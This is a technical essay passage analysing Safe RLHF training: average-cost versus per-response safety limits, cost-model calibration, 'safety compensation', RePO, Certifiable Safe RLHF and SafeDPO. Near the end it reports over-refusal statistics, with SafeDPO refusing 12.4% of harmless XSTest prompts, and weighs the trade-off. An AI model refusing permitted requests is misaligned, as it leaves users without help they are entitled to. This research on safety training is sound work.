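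This is a persuasive argument for limits over fixed penalties. It is a weaker argument for averages, since a per-response limit also stops penalizing a response once it scores as safe. The multiplier also didn't always stop pushing costs down in time. Liu and colleagues tested Beaver-v1 on 2,000 prompts with five responses each. Its training threshold had been 0, but its average cost was −11.64. Its average reward was 0.39, compared with 1.78 for a Llama 2 model with ordinary fine-tuning. The base models differ, and the scores may not be on exactly the scale used to train Beaver-v1. Still, a gap that large suggests that the first round gave up more helpfulness than its limit required.

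Dai and colleagues also chose the stopping point themselves instead of leaving it to the multiplier. They saved the model at different stages of training, then used a small human evaluation and a separate pair of scoring models to pick a version that was "sufficiently trained but not over-optimized". They did the same for the methods they compared against, so the comparison is fair. However, some of the balance in the final models came from this selection.

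### One score for each prompt

In robot learning, costs arrive throughout an episode. A language model also acts in steps, producing a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Dai and colleagues train it with PPO, an algorithm built for sequences of actions. But the cost model scores only the finished response, so the last token receives the whole cost and every earlier token has a cost of zero. Once the model chooses a token, nothing else affects the next state, which is the text so far plus that token.

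The sequential problem therefore reduces to a single choice of response, which gets one score for helpfulness and one for harm. PPO still assigns credit to individual tokens during training, but this doesn't change what the limit applies to.

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is the reference model reweighted towards responses with a high penalised reward, $r - \lambda c$, by the formula that Chittepu and colleagues also use. Liu and colleagues use this result to avoid reinforcement learning. They use the reward and cost models to decide which of two existing responses has the higher penalised reward, train the policy directly on these preferences, measure its average cost, and adjust $\lambda$. In their tests, a model trained this way with $\lambda = 0.4$ had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58, just inside a limit of 0.

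However, much of the robotics toolkit no longer applies. A robot that has spent 20 of its 25 permitted steps in hazards can drive carefully for the rest of the episode, and *Sauté RL* relies on this. A language model's episode ends with its answer, so it has no chance to be careful after a harmful one.

A robot's cost limit adds up small violations within each episode and then averages the totals over episodes. In single-response training there is nothing to add up, so the limit only averages over responses. A harmful response can then be offset only by a safer response elsewhere, usually to another person. Averages were better suited to the telephone networks that Altman had in mind, because a caller who loses one packet still benefits from the thousands that arrive. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, by contrast, gains nothing from the excellent answers it gave to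 others.

Scoring only the finished text also loses detail. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer, then discussed which weapons might suit, then declined again. A robot simulator would have recorded exactly which steps went wrong, but the cost model gives the whole response a single number.

### Mistakes during training

Achiam and colleagues wanted robots to stay within the limit throughout training, because an arm that is still learning can hit somebody. This matters much less in Safe RLHF. During constrained training, the policy's responses go to the reward and cost models and nobody acts on them, so a terrible response only wastes a little computing time. The multiplier lets costs exceed the limit before it adjusts, which was a serious drawback in robotics but hardly matters here, so long as the finished model complies.

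Training the cost model requires examples of harmful responses. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. Among the pairs they collected for labelling, the share in which both responses were unsafe fell from 44% in the first round to 6% in the third.

Crowdworkers had to read harmful responses to label them, and Dai and colleagues arranged regular in-person meetings to look after the workers' mental health. The expected-cost limit probably reduced the number of harmful responses they read after the first round, because the later responses came from models already trained under the limit.

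One of the better arguments for a cost budget is that a robot needs some allowance for mistakes while it learns. This argument doesn't carry over to Safe RLHF, because a language model can make its training mistakes in private, where they do little damage. The developer can let the model produce any amount of harmful text during training and still hold the released model to a far stricter standard, so the need to explore can't justify tolerating harm in the finished model. The argument does apply if a model learns while it is dealing with real users or operating real software.

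### What became of the average

The Peking University group kept building on the method with *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a larger dataset of 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Minor harm is temporary and needs no outside help to put right, while severe harm often affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to deal with. With these labels, a severe harm could count for much more than a minor one towards a cost limit. But the group used the severity labels to train a moderation model, which classifies conversations. The cost model still learned from comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels, and the training still used a multiplier.

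Safe RLHF compared this constrained training with ordinary RLHF, which used a single overall preference. For three generations of Alpaca models, judges preferred the constrained version to the original model for harmlessness in 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons. They preferred the ordinary RLHF version to the original in 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8%. The constrained models did better each time, though only negligibly in the first generation.

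*SafeSora* (2024) collected the same kind of separate labels for videos generated from written prompts. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the whole method to models that take images as well as text. They again state the goal in its strict form, requiring every response to score as safe, but then train on a moving average of cost. Unlike the 2023 paper, *Safe RLHF-V* does not comment on this substitution.

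The version of Safe RLHF for models that handle images puts a ceiling on the multiplier, because an unrestricted multiplier could make the model collapse. In the training run described, the multiplier rose quickly to the ceiling and stayed there while harmful responses became rarer. It then oscillated as the average cost hovered near the threshold, and finally fell to zero. The ceiling makes training more stable but weakens the limit, because if the average cost were still too high with the multiplier at its maximum, the method could not increase the penalty any further.

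The adjustable multiplier again did better than fixed weights. On Qwen2-VL-7B, an open image-and-text model, results with fixed weights varied widely with the value chosen, and some values produced gibberish. With the adjustable multiplier, the trained model beat the original in about 70% of comparisons for both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value. The scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B reflect that the limit only requires a model to be safe enough, not as safe as possible. On the group's own test set, GPT-4o preferred the constrained model to the original for safety 58% of the time and for helpfulness 77% of the time. A model trained for safety alone won 96% of the safety comparisons.

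Other researchers now treat limiting the average cost as the default. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard objective for constrained RLHF and reuses the group's published cost model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) calls alternating updates of the policy and multiplier the standard approach. Even *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty, applies the penalty only when the average cost of a batch of responses exceeds the threshold.

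*Safe RLHF-V* checks individual responses outside the constrained training. A separate guard model screens each answer, rejects those it classifies as harmful and has the main model try again. Ji and colleagues report that five rounds of this improved safety by an average of 40.9%, compared with 34.2% for the constrained training, although the two figures may not be directly comparable. The guard's more accurate version still wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless examples.

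## What the cost score measures and what its average hides

A limit on average cost is meaningful only if the individual costs are. In robot benchmarks, the cost is usually a count, such as the number of steps the robot spends in a hazard. In Safe RLHF, a network estimates how annotators would judge a response, and its scores can be negative.

### How the cost model finds zero

Dai and colleagues' cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together. For each pair of responses to a prompt, write $C_1$ for the score of the response that annotators judged more harmful and $C_2$ for the score of the other. Let the label $\ell$ be $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The loss for the pair is then

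$$-\log\sigma(C_1 - C_2)\;-\;\log\sigma(\ell_1 C_1)\;-\;\log\sigma(\ell_2 C_2).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The other two terms are small when unsafe responses score well above zero and safe responses score well below it.

Suppose the unsafe response scores 2 and the safe one −1. The comparison adds 0.05 to the loss and the labels add 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If both scores rise by 2, the comparison term stays the same, but the total rises to 1.38 because the safe response now scores 1, on the unsafe side of zero. The labels therefore fix the zero point. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary borderline response that scores 0.

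They also tried using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, and found it much less efficient at reducing harm. A classifier is trained to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, but not to judge which of two unsafe responses is worse.

On test data, the cost models performed as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the more harmful of two responses | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
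| Classified a response correctly as safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The ranking results are respectable, since annotators agreed on safety only 67% of the time. Classification probably got harder after the first round because the later responses came from models that had already had safety training, so fewer were blatantly harmful.

An error rate of 14% in the third round is high for this purpose, because workers labeled only 2.45% of the final model's responses as harmful. If the cost model erred equally often on safe and unsafe responses, about seven in eight of the responses it flagged would be false alarms.

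### Log-odds rather than damage

The label terms also determine what the score means, because they train the network so that $\sigma(C)$ is the probability that annotators would call the response unsafe. This makes $C$ the logarithm of the odds. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, a score of 5 means 99.3%, and a score of 10 means 99.995%. Raising the score from 5 to 10 therefore means a slightly higher probability that annotators would object, not twice the harm. An unmistakable insult could easily score higher than a subtle but dangerous mistake about a drug dose.

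When annotators consistently find one response worse than another, their comparisons push the two scores apart, so among responses to the same prompt, a higher score may partly reflect greater harm. But annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so the data don't measure how much worse a recipe for poison is than an insult in another conversation.

This is a general weakness of learning from comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only comparisons between responses can always find the model its developer would prefer. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while another makes two trivial improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Repeating the comparisons would not help, because nearly everyone prefers the accurate medical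 answer and nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake. The Bradley-Terry model would therefore assign the medical correction and the spelling correction the same size. Safe RLHF's labels would at least place the dangerous medical answer's cost above zero, but they don't measure how far above.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. On pairs held back from training, a model trained on the payments predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. That's encouraging, although one would expect training on payments to help a model predict them. The method also suits helpfulness better than harm, since how much an answer is worth to its reader can be very different from how much it harms somebody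 else.

Other evidence supports the cost score. Ji and colleagues asked annotators to grade the safety of responses on a short scale and compared the grades with the cost model's scores. The scores rose as the grades got worse, and a score of zero fell between the lowest safe grade and the highest unsafe one. This supports the zero point and suggests that the scores put responses in a sensible order on average. It doesn't show that equal steps in score are equal steps in harm, because nobody established that moving from grade 3 to grade 2 adds as much harm as moving from 2 to 1.

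The scale of the scores can also change between training rounds. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues added 0.01 times the squared score to the cost model's loss, which discourages extreme scores. The extra loss is 0.09 for a score of 3 but 1 for a score of 10. The same response could therefore score closer to zero in round two than in round one.

### What a non-negative cost guarantees

Robot costs such as steps in a hazard are never negative, and this makes a limit on their average more informative than it looks. Suppose the cost $C$ can't fall below zero, and consider the cases in which it reaches some level $t$. Each of them adds at least $t$ to the total, and the remaining cases can't subtract anything. The average is therefore at least $t$ times the share of such cases:

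$$\mathbb{E}[C] \;\ge\; t\,\Pr(C \ge t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(C \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{t}.$$

By Markov's inequality, if a robot's average cost per episode is within the usual budget of 25, at most 10% of its episodes can cost 250 or more, and at most 1% can cost 2,500 or more. The bound is often loose, but it holds for any policy and any distribution of costs.

If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, the average cost is the share of responses that are harmful. An expected-cost limit of 0.001 then allows one harmful response in a thousand.

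Safe RLHF loses both properties because safe responses have negative scores. The theory permits this, since a constrained Markov decision process allows costs of either sign and the multiplier works the same way with both. The algorithm could therefore move from robots to language models without any sign of trouble, although its limit had become much weaker.

### Safety compensation

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for cases where very safe responses offset harmful ones, so that the average cost still meets the limit. In their two-prompt example, one response has a cost of −10 and the other has a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, even though the second response is harmful.

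This model would narrowly fail the stricter threshold of −3 from Safe RLHF's later rounds. Lowering the safe response's score from −10 to −11 would bring the average down to −3 without changing the harmful response. If the scores are read as log-odds, this reduces the chance that annotators would object to the safe response from about 0.005% to 0.002%, which makes no practical difference.

Suppose every harmful response scores 5 and every safe one −10. A limit of 0 on the average score then allows up to two thirds of responses to be harmful, and a limit of −3 allows up to 47%. If the safe responses improve to −20, the same limit of −3 allows up to 68%. The limit therefore permits more harmful responses as the safe ones score lower, whereas a robot can't use safer behavior to offset harm in this way.

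A floor on the score would restore a version of Markov's inequality. If no response can score below $-b$, then $C + b$ is never negative, and

$$\Pr(C \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C] + b}{t + b}.$$

With a floor of −20 and an average of −3, at most 17/25 of responses, or 68%, can score 5 or more, exactly as in the example. So the guarantee is very weak unless the floor is close to zero.

Training does not particularly discourage the policy from offsetting high-cost answers with low-cost ones. For a given multiplier, the penalised reward $R - \lambda C$ improves by the same amount whether a cost falls from 5 to 4 or from −10 to −11. Training therefore favours whichever change reduces helpfulness less, which may be adding another warning to an answer that was already safe.

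Peng and colleagues looked for the problem in trained models. They used Safe RLHF's published cost model to score responses to a set of safety test prompts:

| Model | Average cost | Share of responses scored as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 56% |
| Alpaca-7B after Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on Alpaca's data | 7.51 | 58% |
| The same Llama model after Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23% |

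Both trained models have average costs far below a limit of 0 or even −3, but the cost model classifies nearly a quarter of the second model's responses as harmful. The average is still informative, since it fell in both cases along with the share of harmful responses. But a developer couldn't have inferred the 23% from −6.92 alone. Many of the prompts were meant to elicit harmful answers, so the shares would be lower in ordinary use.

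In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although almost half of its responses were harmful. Further training under the expected-cost limit did not make the model safer, because the limit did not require any change to the harmful responses. Their remedy is to count only the positive part of each cost, so that very safe responses no longer offset harmful ones in the average.

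### The case for averages

There is still a good argument for developers to limit the average cost, provided that the cost measures true harm. Popular models give an enormous number of responses, and what matters to society is the total harm they do. If a model gives $n$ responses with an average harm of $\mu$, the expected total is $n\mu$. When the responses fail independently, the actual total will be very close to this. For example, suppose a model gives 100 million responses, each with a one in 10,000 chance of doing one unit of harm. The expected total is 10,000 units with a standard deviation of about 100, so the actual total will almost certainly be within 5% of 10,000.

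A limit on average harm would therefore also limit total harm, at least for a known number of responses. It would also let the developer focus on the failures that do the most damage. A rule that forbids harmful responses, by contrast, treats a rude remark and a deadly mistake as equal violations. Public health officials reason similarly when they compare treatments by the total illness each prevents.

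The argument holds only if cost is measured in units of harm, but the score is measured in log-odds. A total of 10,000 could reflect only confidence that annotators would object to some insults. The score can also be negative, so each polite refusal lowers the total, even though a refusal in one conversation does not repair an injury in another.

The total harm must also equal the sum of the individual harms. This is roughly true of rude remarks to different people, but not of a leaked password, where the first disclosure does most of the damage and the thousandth adds almost nothing. The harm from a false rumour can exceed the sum, because telling one person may do nothing, while telling a million people on the eve of an election could change the result.

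Independence is especially doubtful because every user talks to copies of the same model. A phrase that gets round the safety training for one person will usually work for the next. Suppose that the model does no harm on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day a newly discovered weakness makes 1% of its responses harmful. The average is still one in 10,000. But at 100 million responses a day, the daily total is either zero or a million. The expected total of 10,000 a day is correct whether or not the harms are independent, but it is a much worse guide to what will happen on a given day when they aren't.

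The last difficulty is irreversible catastrophe. An expected total treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equivalent to 10,000 certain deaths. Some people would accept that, but others would give up a great deal to avoid risking the larger disaster, particularly if society couldn't recover from it. Wagner and colleagues made a similar objection to cost budgets for robots when any violation would be catastrophic. An average can include such disasters by giving them enormous costs, but then the result depends almost entirely on guesses about how bad and how likely they are.

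The argument for averages is therefore sound for harms that are frequent, mild and unrelated to one another, such as small factual errors or brusque replies, if the scale used to measure them starts at zero. It is much weaker for the crimes and weapons that make up much of Safe RLHF's harm categories.

### Grading harm by severity

The cost score ignores how bad a harm is, which is its most obvious gap, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* addresses this with severity labels. Ji and colleagues class accidentally revealing a friend's contact details as minor harm, disclosing somebody's health records as moderate, and a breach exposing millions of people's records as severe. The moderate level is very wide, since it can include a person's death.

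Suppose a developer used these levels to set the cost at 0 for a safe response, 1 for a minor harm, 10 for a moderate one and 1,000 for a severe one. By Markov's inequality, a limit of 0.01 on the average cost would allow at most one severe response in 100,000, one moderate or worse response in 1,000, and one harmful response of any kind in 100. These bounds are far more useful than an average of −3. The values 1, 10 and 1,000 are a value judgement, but they are explicit, so other people can dispute them.

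Scoring severe harms at 1,000 points would still require recognising them reliably. Ji and colleagues' moderation model identified severity with 85% accuracy overall, but it caught only 64% of severe cases, and 29% of the cases it labelled severe were not. It labelled 2.65% of the non-severe examples severe. At 1,000 points each, those false alarms alone would produce an average cost of 26.5, or 2,650 times the limit. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in everyday conversations than in their data, which contain many harmful exchanges, but it would have to be below one in 100,000 to leave any room within the limit.

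The levels also describe harmful events rather than how much a response contributes to them. A vague remark about a terrorist attack and a workable plan for one concern the same severe event, though the plan is much more dangerous.

### A cost between zero and one

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, in its June 2026 version, trains its cost model more simply, using only safe and unsafe labels and no comparisons. The model produces a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 labelled examples, including many harmless answers that contained alarming words, so that it would learn to judge meaning rather than vocabulary. They labelled a response unsafe if it could assist a malicious user, whatever the user's apparent intention.

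This change removes safety compensation in its original form. Converted to probabilities, the costs of −10 and 5 in Peng and colleagues' example become 0.00005 and 0.993. Their average is about 0.5, which is above any sensible limit. If the probabilities are accurate, the average is the expected share of harmful responses. The limit still needs to be low. The paper uses 0.5 as the boundary between safe and unsafe for a single response, but a limit of 0.5 on the average would allow half of all responses to be certainly harmful.

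The paper also makes two criticisms of Safe RLHF's cost model, and the evidence for them is mixed. The first is that comparisons outweigh labels, because five responses form ten pairs but have only five labels. In a small worked example, this imbalance raises a safe response's best score to 0.1, on the unsafe side of zero, because annotators found it slightly worse than another safe response with a score of −0.9. But the example counts each label once, whereas Dai and colleagues' formula counts both responses' labels every time a pair appears. When the labels are counted that way, the best score stays on the safe side of zero, at −0.45, however many times the pair appears.

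The other criticism is that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. It gave an unsafe score to a reply that refused to help with social engineering and called the practice dangerous. *XSTest* is a benchmark that includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words. Human reviewers approved 221 of the Safe RLHF model's answers to these prompts. The new cost model scored 225 of the answers as safe, while Safe RLHF's cost model scored only 18 as safe.

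In a test on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own data, the old cost model identified all 534 unsafe responses but also labelled 422 of the 466 safe ones unsafe. Its accuracy was 58%, compared with the 84–96% that Dai and colleagues report. A new cost model trained on the same data reached 97%. The old model's result is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' experiments, in which a published Safe RLHF cost model scored 91% of one model's responses as safe. A difference in version, input format or cut-off could explain the discrepancy. A misplaced zero point, the score that separates safe from unsafe, would produce no missed harms and many false alarms even if the model ranked responses well.

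*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also tested how much the new cost model contributes to training. With Safe RLHF's cost model and multiplier, human reviewers judged 64.0% of the trained model's responses safe. Replacing only the cost model raised this to 75.3%, and replacing only the multiplier with a fixed penalty raised it to 70.3%. Both changes together raised it to 93.6%. The test prompts and the new cost model's training data both came from the project's own collection, so the test favours the new method. Still, the result suggests that a classifier can provide a good training signal. Dai and colleagues found otherwise with theirs, and the more carefully chosen examples may explain the difference.

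The paper acknowledges that its labels don't capture degrees of harm. A response that is certainly an insult and one that certainly explains how to make nerve gas both get a cost score of 1. A policy could therefore replace a hundred insults with a hundred explanations of how to make nerve gas without changing its average cost.

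## Requiring every response to be safe

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe, but settled for a limit on average harm because they thought a limit on each response would be too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since found fairly simple ways to train models towards the stricter limit. Their models usually give fewer harmful answers than models trained under an average limit, but some also refuse more harmless requests.

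### How the two limits change a model's answers

Under an average limit, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$, with the same multiplier $\lambda$ for every prompt. For a per-response limit, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, derive a simpler solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } c(x,y) > 0. \end{cases}$$

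Requiring every response to be safe gives harmful responses a probability of zero. Safe responses are then judged on reward alone, so a cost score just below zero is as good as one far below it. No multiplier is shared across prompts, so each prompt has a separate solution.

An example shows how different the two policies can be. Take $\beta = 1$ and a prompt with three possible responses:

- A refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −5. The reference model gives it 50% of the time.
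- A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. The reference model gives it 30% of the time.
- A harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 4. The reference model gives it 20% of the time.

Under the per-response limit, the refusal has weight 0.5 × $e^0$ = 0.5 and the partial answer has weight 0.3 × $e^2$ ≈ 2.22. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 18% and 82%. Under an average limit of zero, the multiplier settles at about 0.29, where the average cost is zero. The table also includes a stricter average limit of −3, which Safe RLHF used in its later rounds.

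| Policy | Refusal | Partial answer | Harmful answer | Expected reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | −2.0 |
| No limit | 4% | 16% | 80% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Average cost at most 0 | 25% | 35% | 40% | 2.3 | 0 |
| Average cost at most −3 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Every response at most 0 | 18% | 82% | 0% | 1.6 | −1.7 |

The reference model already meets the average limit of zero. Training under that limit raises the share of harmful answers from 20% to 40%, because they earn the most reward and the limit allows more of them. The per-response limit removes harmful answers but lowers expected reward from 2.3 to 1.6.

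Tightening the average limit is a poor substitute for limiting each response. With the average limit at −3, the model is more harmful and less helpful than under the per-response limit. The threshold has to be about −4.4 for the model to give the harmful answer only 1% of the time, and the model then refuses 86% of the time. The refusal scores four points lower than the partial answer, so every increase in $\lambda$ favours refusing over helping safely.

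This problem arises because the safe responses have negative scores. If both safe responses had a cost of 0 and the harmful one had a cost of 1, an average-cost limit of 0.01 would allow the harmful response 1% of the time and leave the safe responses in the same proportions relative to each other as under the per-response limit.

Sharing one multiplier across prompts can make things worse. Suppose half the prompts were everyday questions whose answers all scored −5. Without any penalty, the average cost over all prompts would be about −1, so $\lambda$ would be zero and the model would give the harmful answer 80% of the time on the other half.

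### Penalising only the harmful responses

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which Peng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, makes a small change to Safe RLHF. It replaces each cost $C$ with its positive part, $\max(C, 0)$, so a harmful response counts in full and a safe one counts as zero. The average of these positive parts can be zero only if practically every response is safe. The strict limit therefore becomes a limit on an average, which reinforcement learning can handle:

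$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big].$$

Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the strict one. If a policy does any harm, increasing $\lambda$ can make its penalty arbitrarily large, so only a harmless policy can be optimal.

After each training step, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average positive cost of the latest batch. It never falls, because this average can't be negative. Wagner and colleagues found that a multiplier that could not fall caused problems for robots with a budget of zero. The problems should be smaller here, because a safe response incurs no penalty however large $\lambda$ becomes. In the example, a $\lambda$ of 2 reduces the probability of the harmful answer to 0.13%, and the partial answer remains more than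 four times as likely as the refusal.

In practice, Peng and colleagues cap $\lambda$ to stop it growing too fast, at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for a smaller Llama model. This weakens the equivalence, because the proof requires that $\lambda$ can grow without limit. Under a cap, the best policy still gives harmful responses some probability, especially those whose cost is just above zero. In the example's units, a cap of 15 multiplies the weight of a response with a cost of 4 by $e^{-60}$, practically zero, but that of a response with a cost of 0.1 by only $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22.

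They also divide the objective for harmful responses by $1+\lambda$, so the weight on cost stays below 1 however large $\lambda$ gets. A rising $\lambda$ then mostly removes the reward that a harmful response earned for being helpful.

The RePO paper's most direct test used the prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. By the end of training, only a few responses in each batch of 128 were unsafe with RePO, compared with about a third with Safe RLHF.

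Their main comparison also included SACPO, a method that trains on preferences for helpfulness and for safety in separate stages:

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
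| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO produced the safest responses on both models, and unlike Safe RLHF it did so without losing helpfulness. Its average cost was also the lowest, although it does not reward cost scores below zero. Perhaps it replaced many harmful answers with clear refusals, which score very low.

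RePO trained against this cost model, so the model is a lenient judge of RePO's responses. GPT-4o rated more than a quarter of them unsafe. It mostly judged responses to different prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable, but it also ranked RePO first.

The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't fully isolate the effect of the positive part, though Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Alpaca-7B, they used Dai and colleagues' published Safe RLHF model instead of training their own. For Llama, they trained both models but gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF.

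### A fixed penalty on the average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a positive part, but takes it after averaging. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C] - d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. The order makes a big difference when costs can be negative. For one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, RePO penalises the average of 0 and 5, which is 2.5. The fixed penalty applies to the average of −10 and 5, which is −2.5, so with a threshold of 0 there is no penalty. The paper's own costs are never negative, so they can't cancel in this way, but the paper states openly that it enforces safety in expectation and not for each response.

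According to its theorem, if no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, a penalty $\lambda$ of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the best policy's average cost within $\varepsilon$ of the limit. That policy also earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit exactly. The reasoning is that exceeding the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ would lose more in penalties than it could gain in reward. But when rewards can be negative, the gain can be as large as $2R_{\max}$, so the penalty should be at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

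With rewards between 0 and 10 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 1,000. The paper instead uses a moderate value chosen by experiment, so we can conclude little about the trained models from the theorem.

The paper rejects per-response limits on the grounds that they would require training against the worst possible response, which would probably be brittle. RePO avoids this problem by averaging the positive costs of sampled responses, but it can only penalise harmful responses that appear in the sample.

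### Learning the strict limit from pairs

SafeDPO avoids reinforcement learning altogether. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In ordinary preference training, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Rearranging this formula expresses the difference in reward between two responses in terms of their probabilities:

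$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until its probabilities predict the annotators' choices.

Kim and colleagues give every harmful response a reward of minus infinity, so any safe response ranks above it. They can train a model to follow this preference by editing the data. Each pair of responses comes with a judgement of which is more helpful and a safety label for each.

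- If the more helpful response is safe, they leave the pair alone.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two, so that the safe one wins.
- If both are unsafe, they discard the pair.

The strict solution is the optimal policy for ordinary DPO on the edited pairs. The method needs no cost model or multiplier. Kim and colleagues add an optional margin that requires a wider gap between safe and unsafe responses. In theory, this doesn't change the optimal policy, because the gap is already infinite under that policy.

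This is a good answer to the claim that the strict limit is impractical, but it requires the reference model to give safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since a model can always refuse. The rewards must also be bounded above and below, and the safety labels must be correct.

The solution also describes an ideal policy that a real network can only approach, because the network gives every text some probability. But Kim and colleagues show that a large enough finite penalty for each harmful response can make harm as rare as desired. In the three-response example, a penalty of 10 leaves the harmful answer at about 0.02%, and each additional 2.3 points makes it roughly ten times rarer.

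The SafeDPO models were trained on about 27,000 pairs of responses from the Peking University group's data. The cost model classified about 97% of SafeDPO's responses as safe, and GPT-4 classified all of them as safe. Results were similar for models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Deleting the pairs in which the more helpful response was unsafe worked much less well, so training seems to require harmful responses as examples of what not to write.

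However, five human annotators saw almost no difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF when they rated two responses from each model to 100 questions. The average safety scores were 0.943 for SafeDPO and 0.932 for Safe RLHF, and the helpfulness scores were 0.499 and 0.497. The model both started from scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. On this evidence, SafeDPO's main advantage is that it is much simpler to train.

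Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3.2 3B with 1,024 test prompts and found that Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, ahead of SafeDPO. This held whether the Peking University group's scoring models or GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

They also found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73 across all the methods, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, which is a reason to be careful with GPT's judgements. GPT-4 gave SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score in Kim and colleagues' tests, but that score may partly reflect the safety of its responses.

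### More refusals of harmless requests

The clearest evidence that requiring every response to be safe makes a model refuse more harmless prompts comes from *XSTest*, the benchmark with harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on its 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses to the harmful prompts, while 15.5% of Safe RLHF's responses were unsafe. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF.

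Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. If harmless requests of this kind were as common as harmful ones, SafeDPO would add less than one unnecessary refusal for each harmful answer it prevented. If they were 100 times as common, it would add about 59. Most people would accept that many refusals to prevent one answer with instructions for a weapon, but few would accept them to prevent one insult.

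Kim and colleagues think the strict limit itself causes the extra refusals. It gives unsafe responses zero probability, so the model becomes more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. An average limit allows unsafe responses a small probability, so the model can give more borderline answers.

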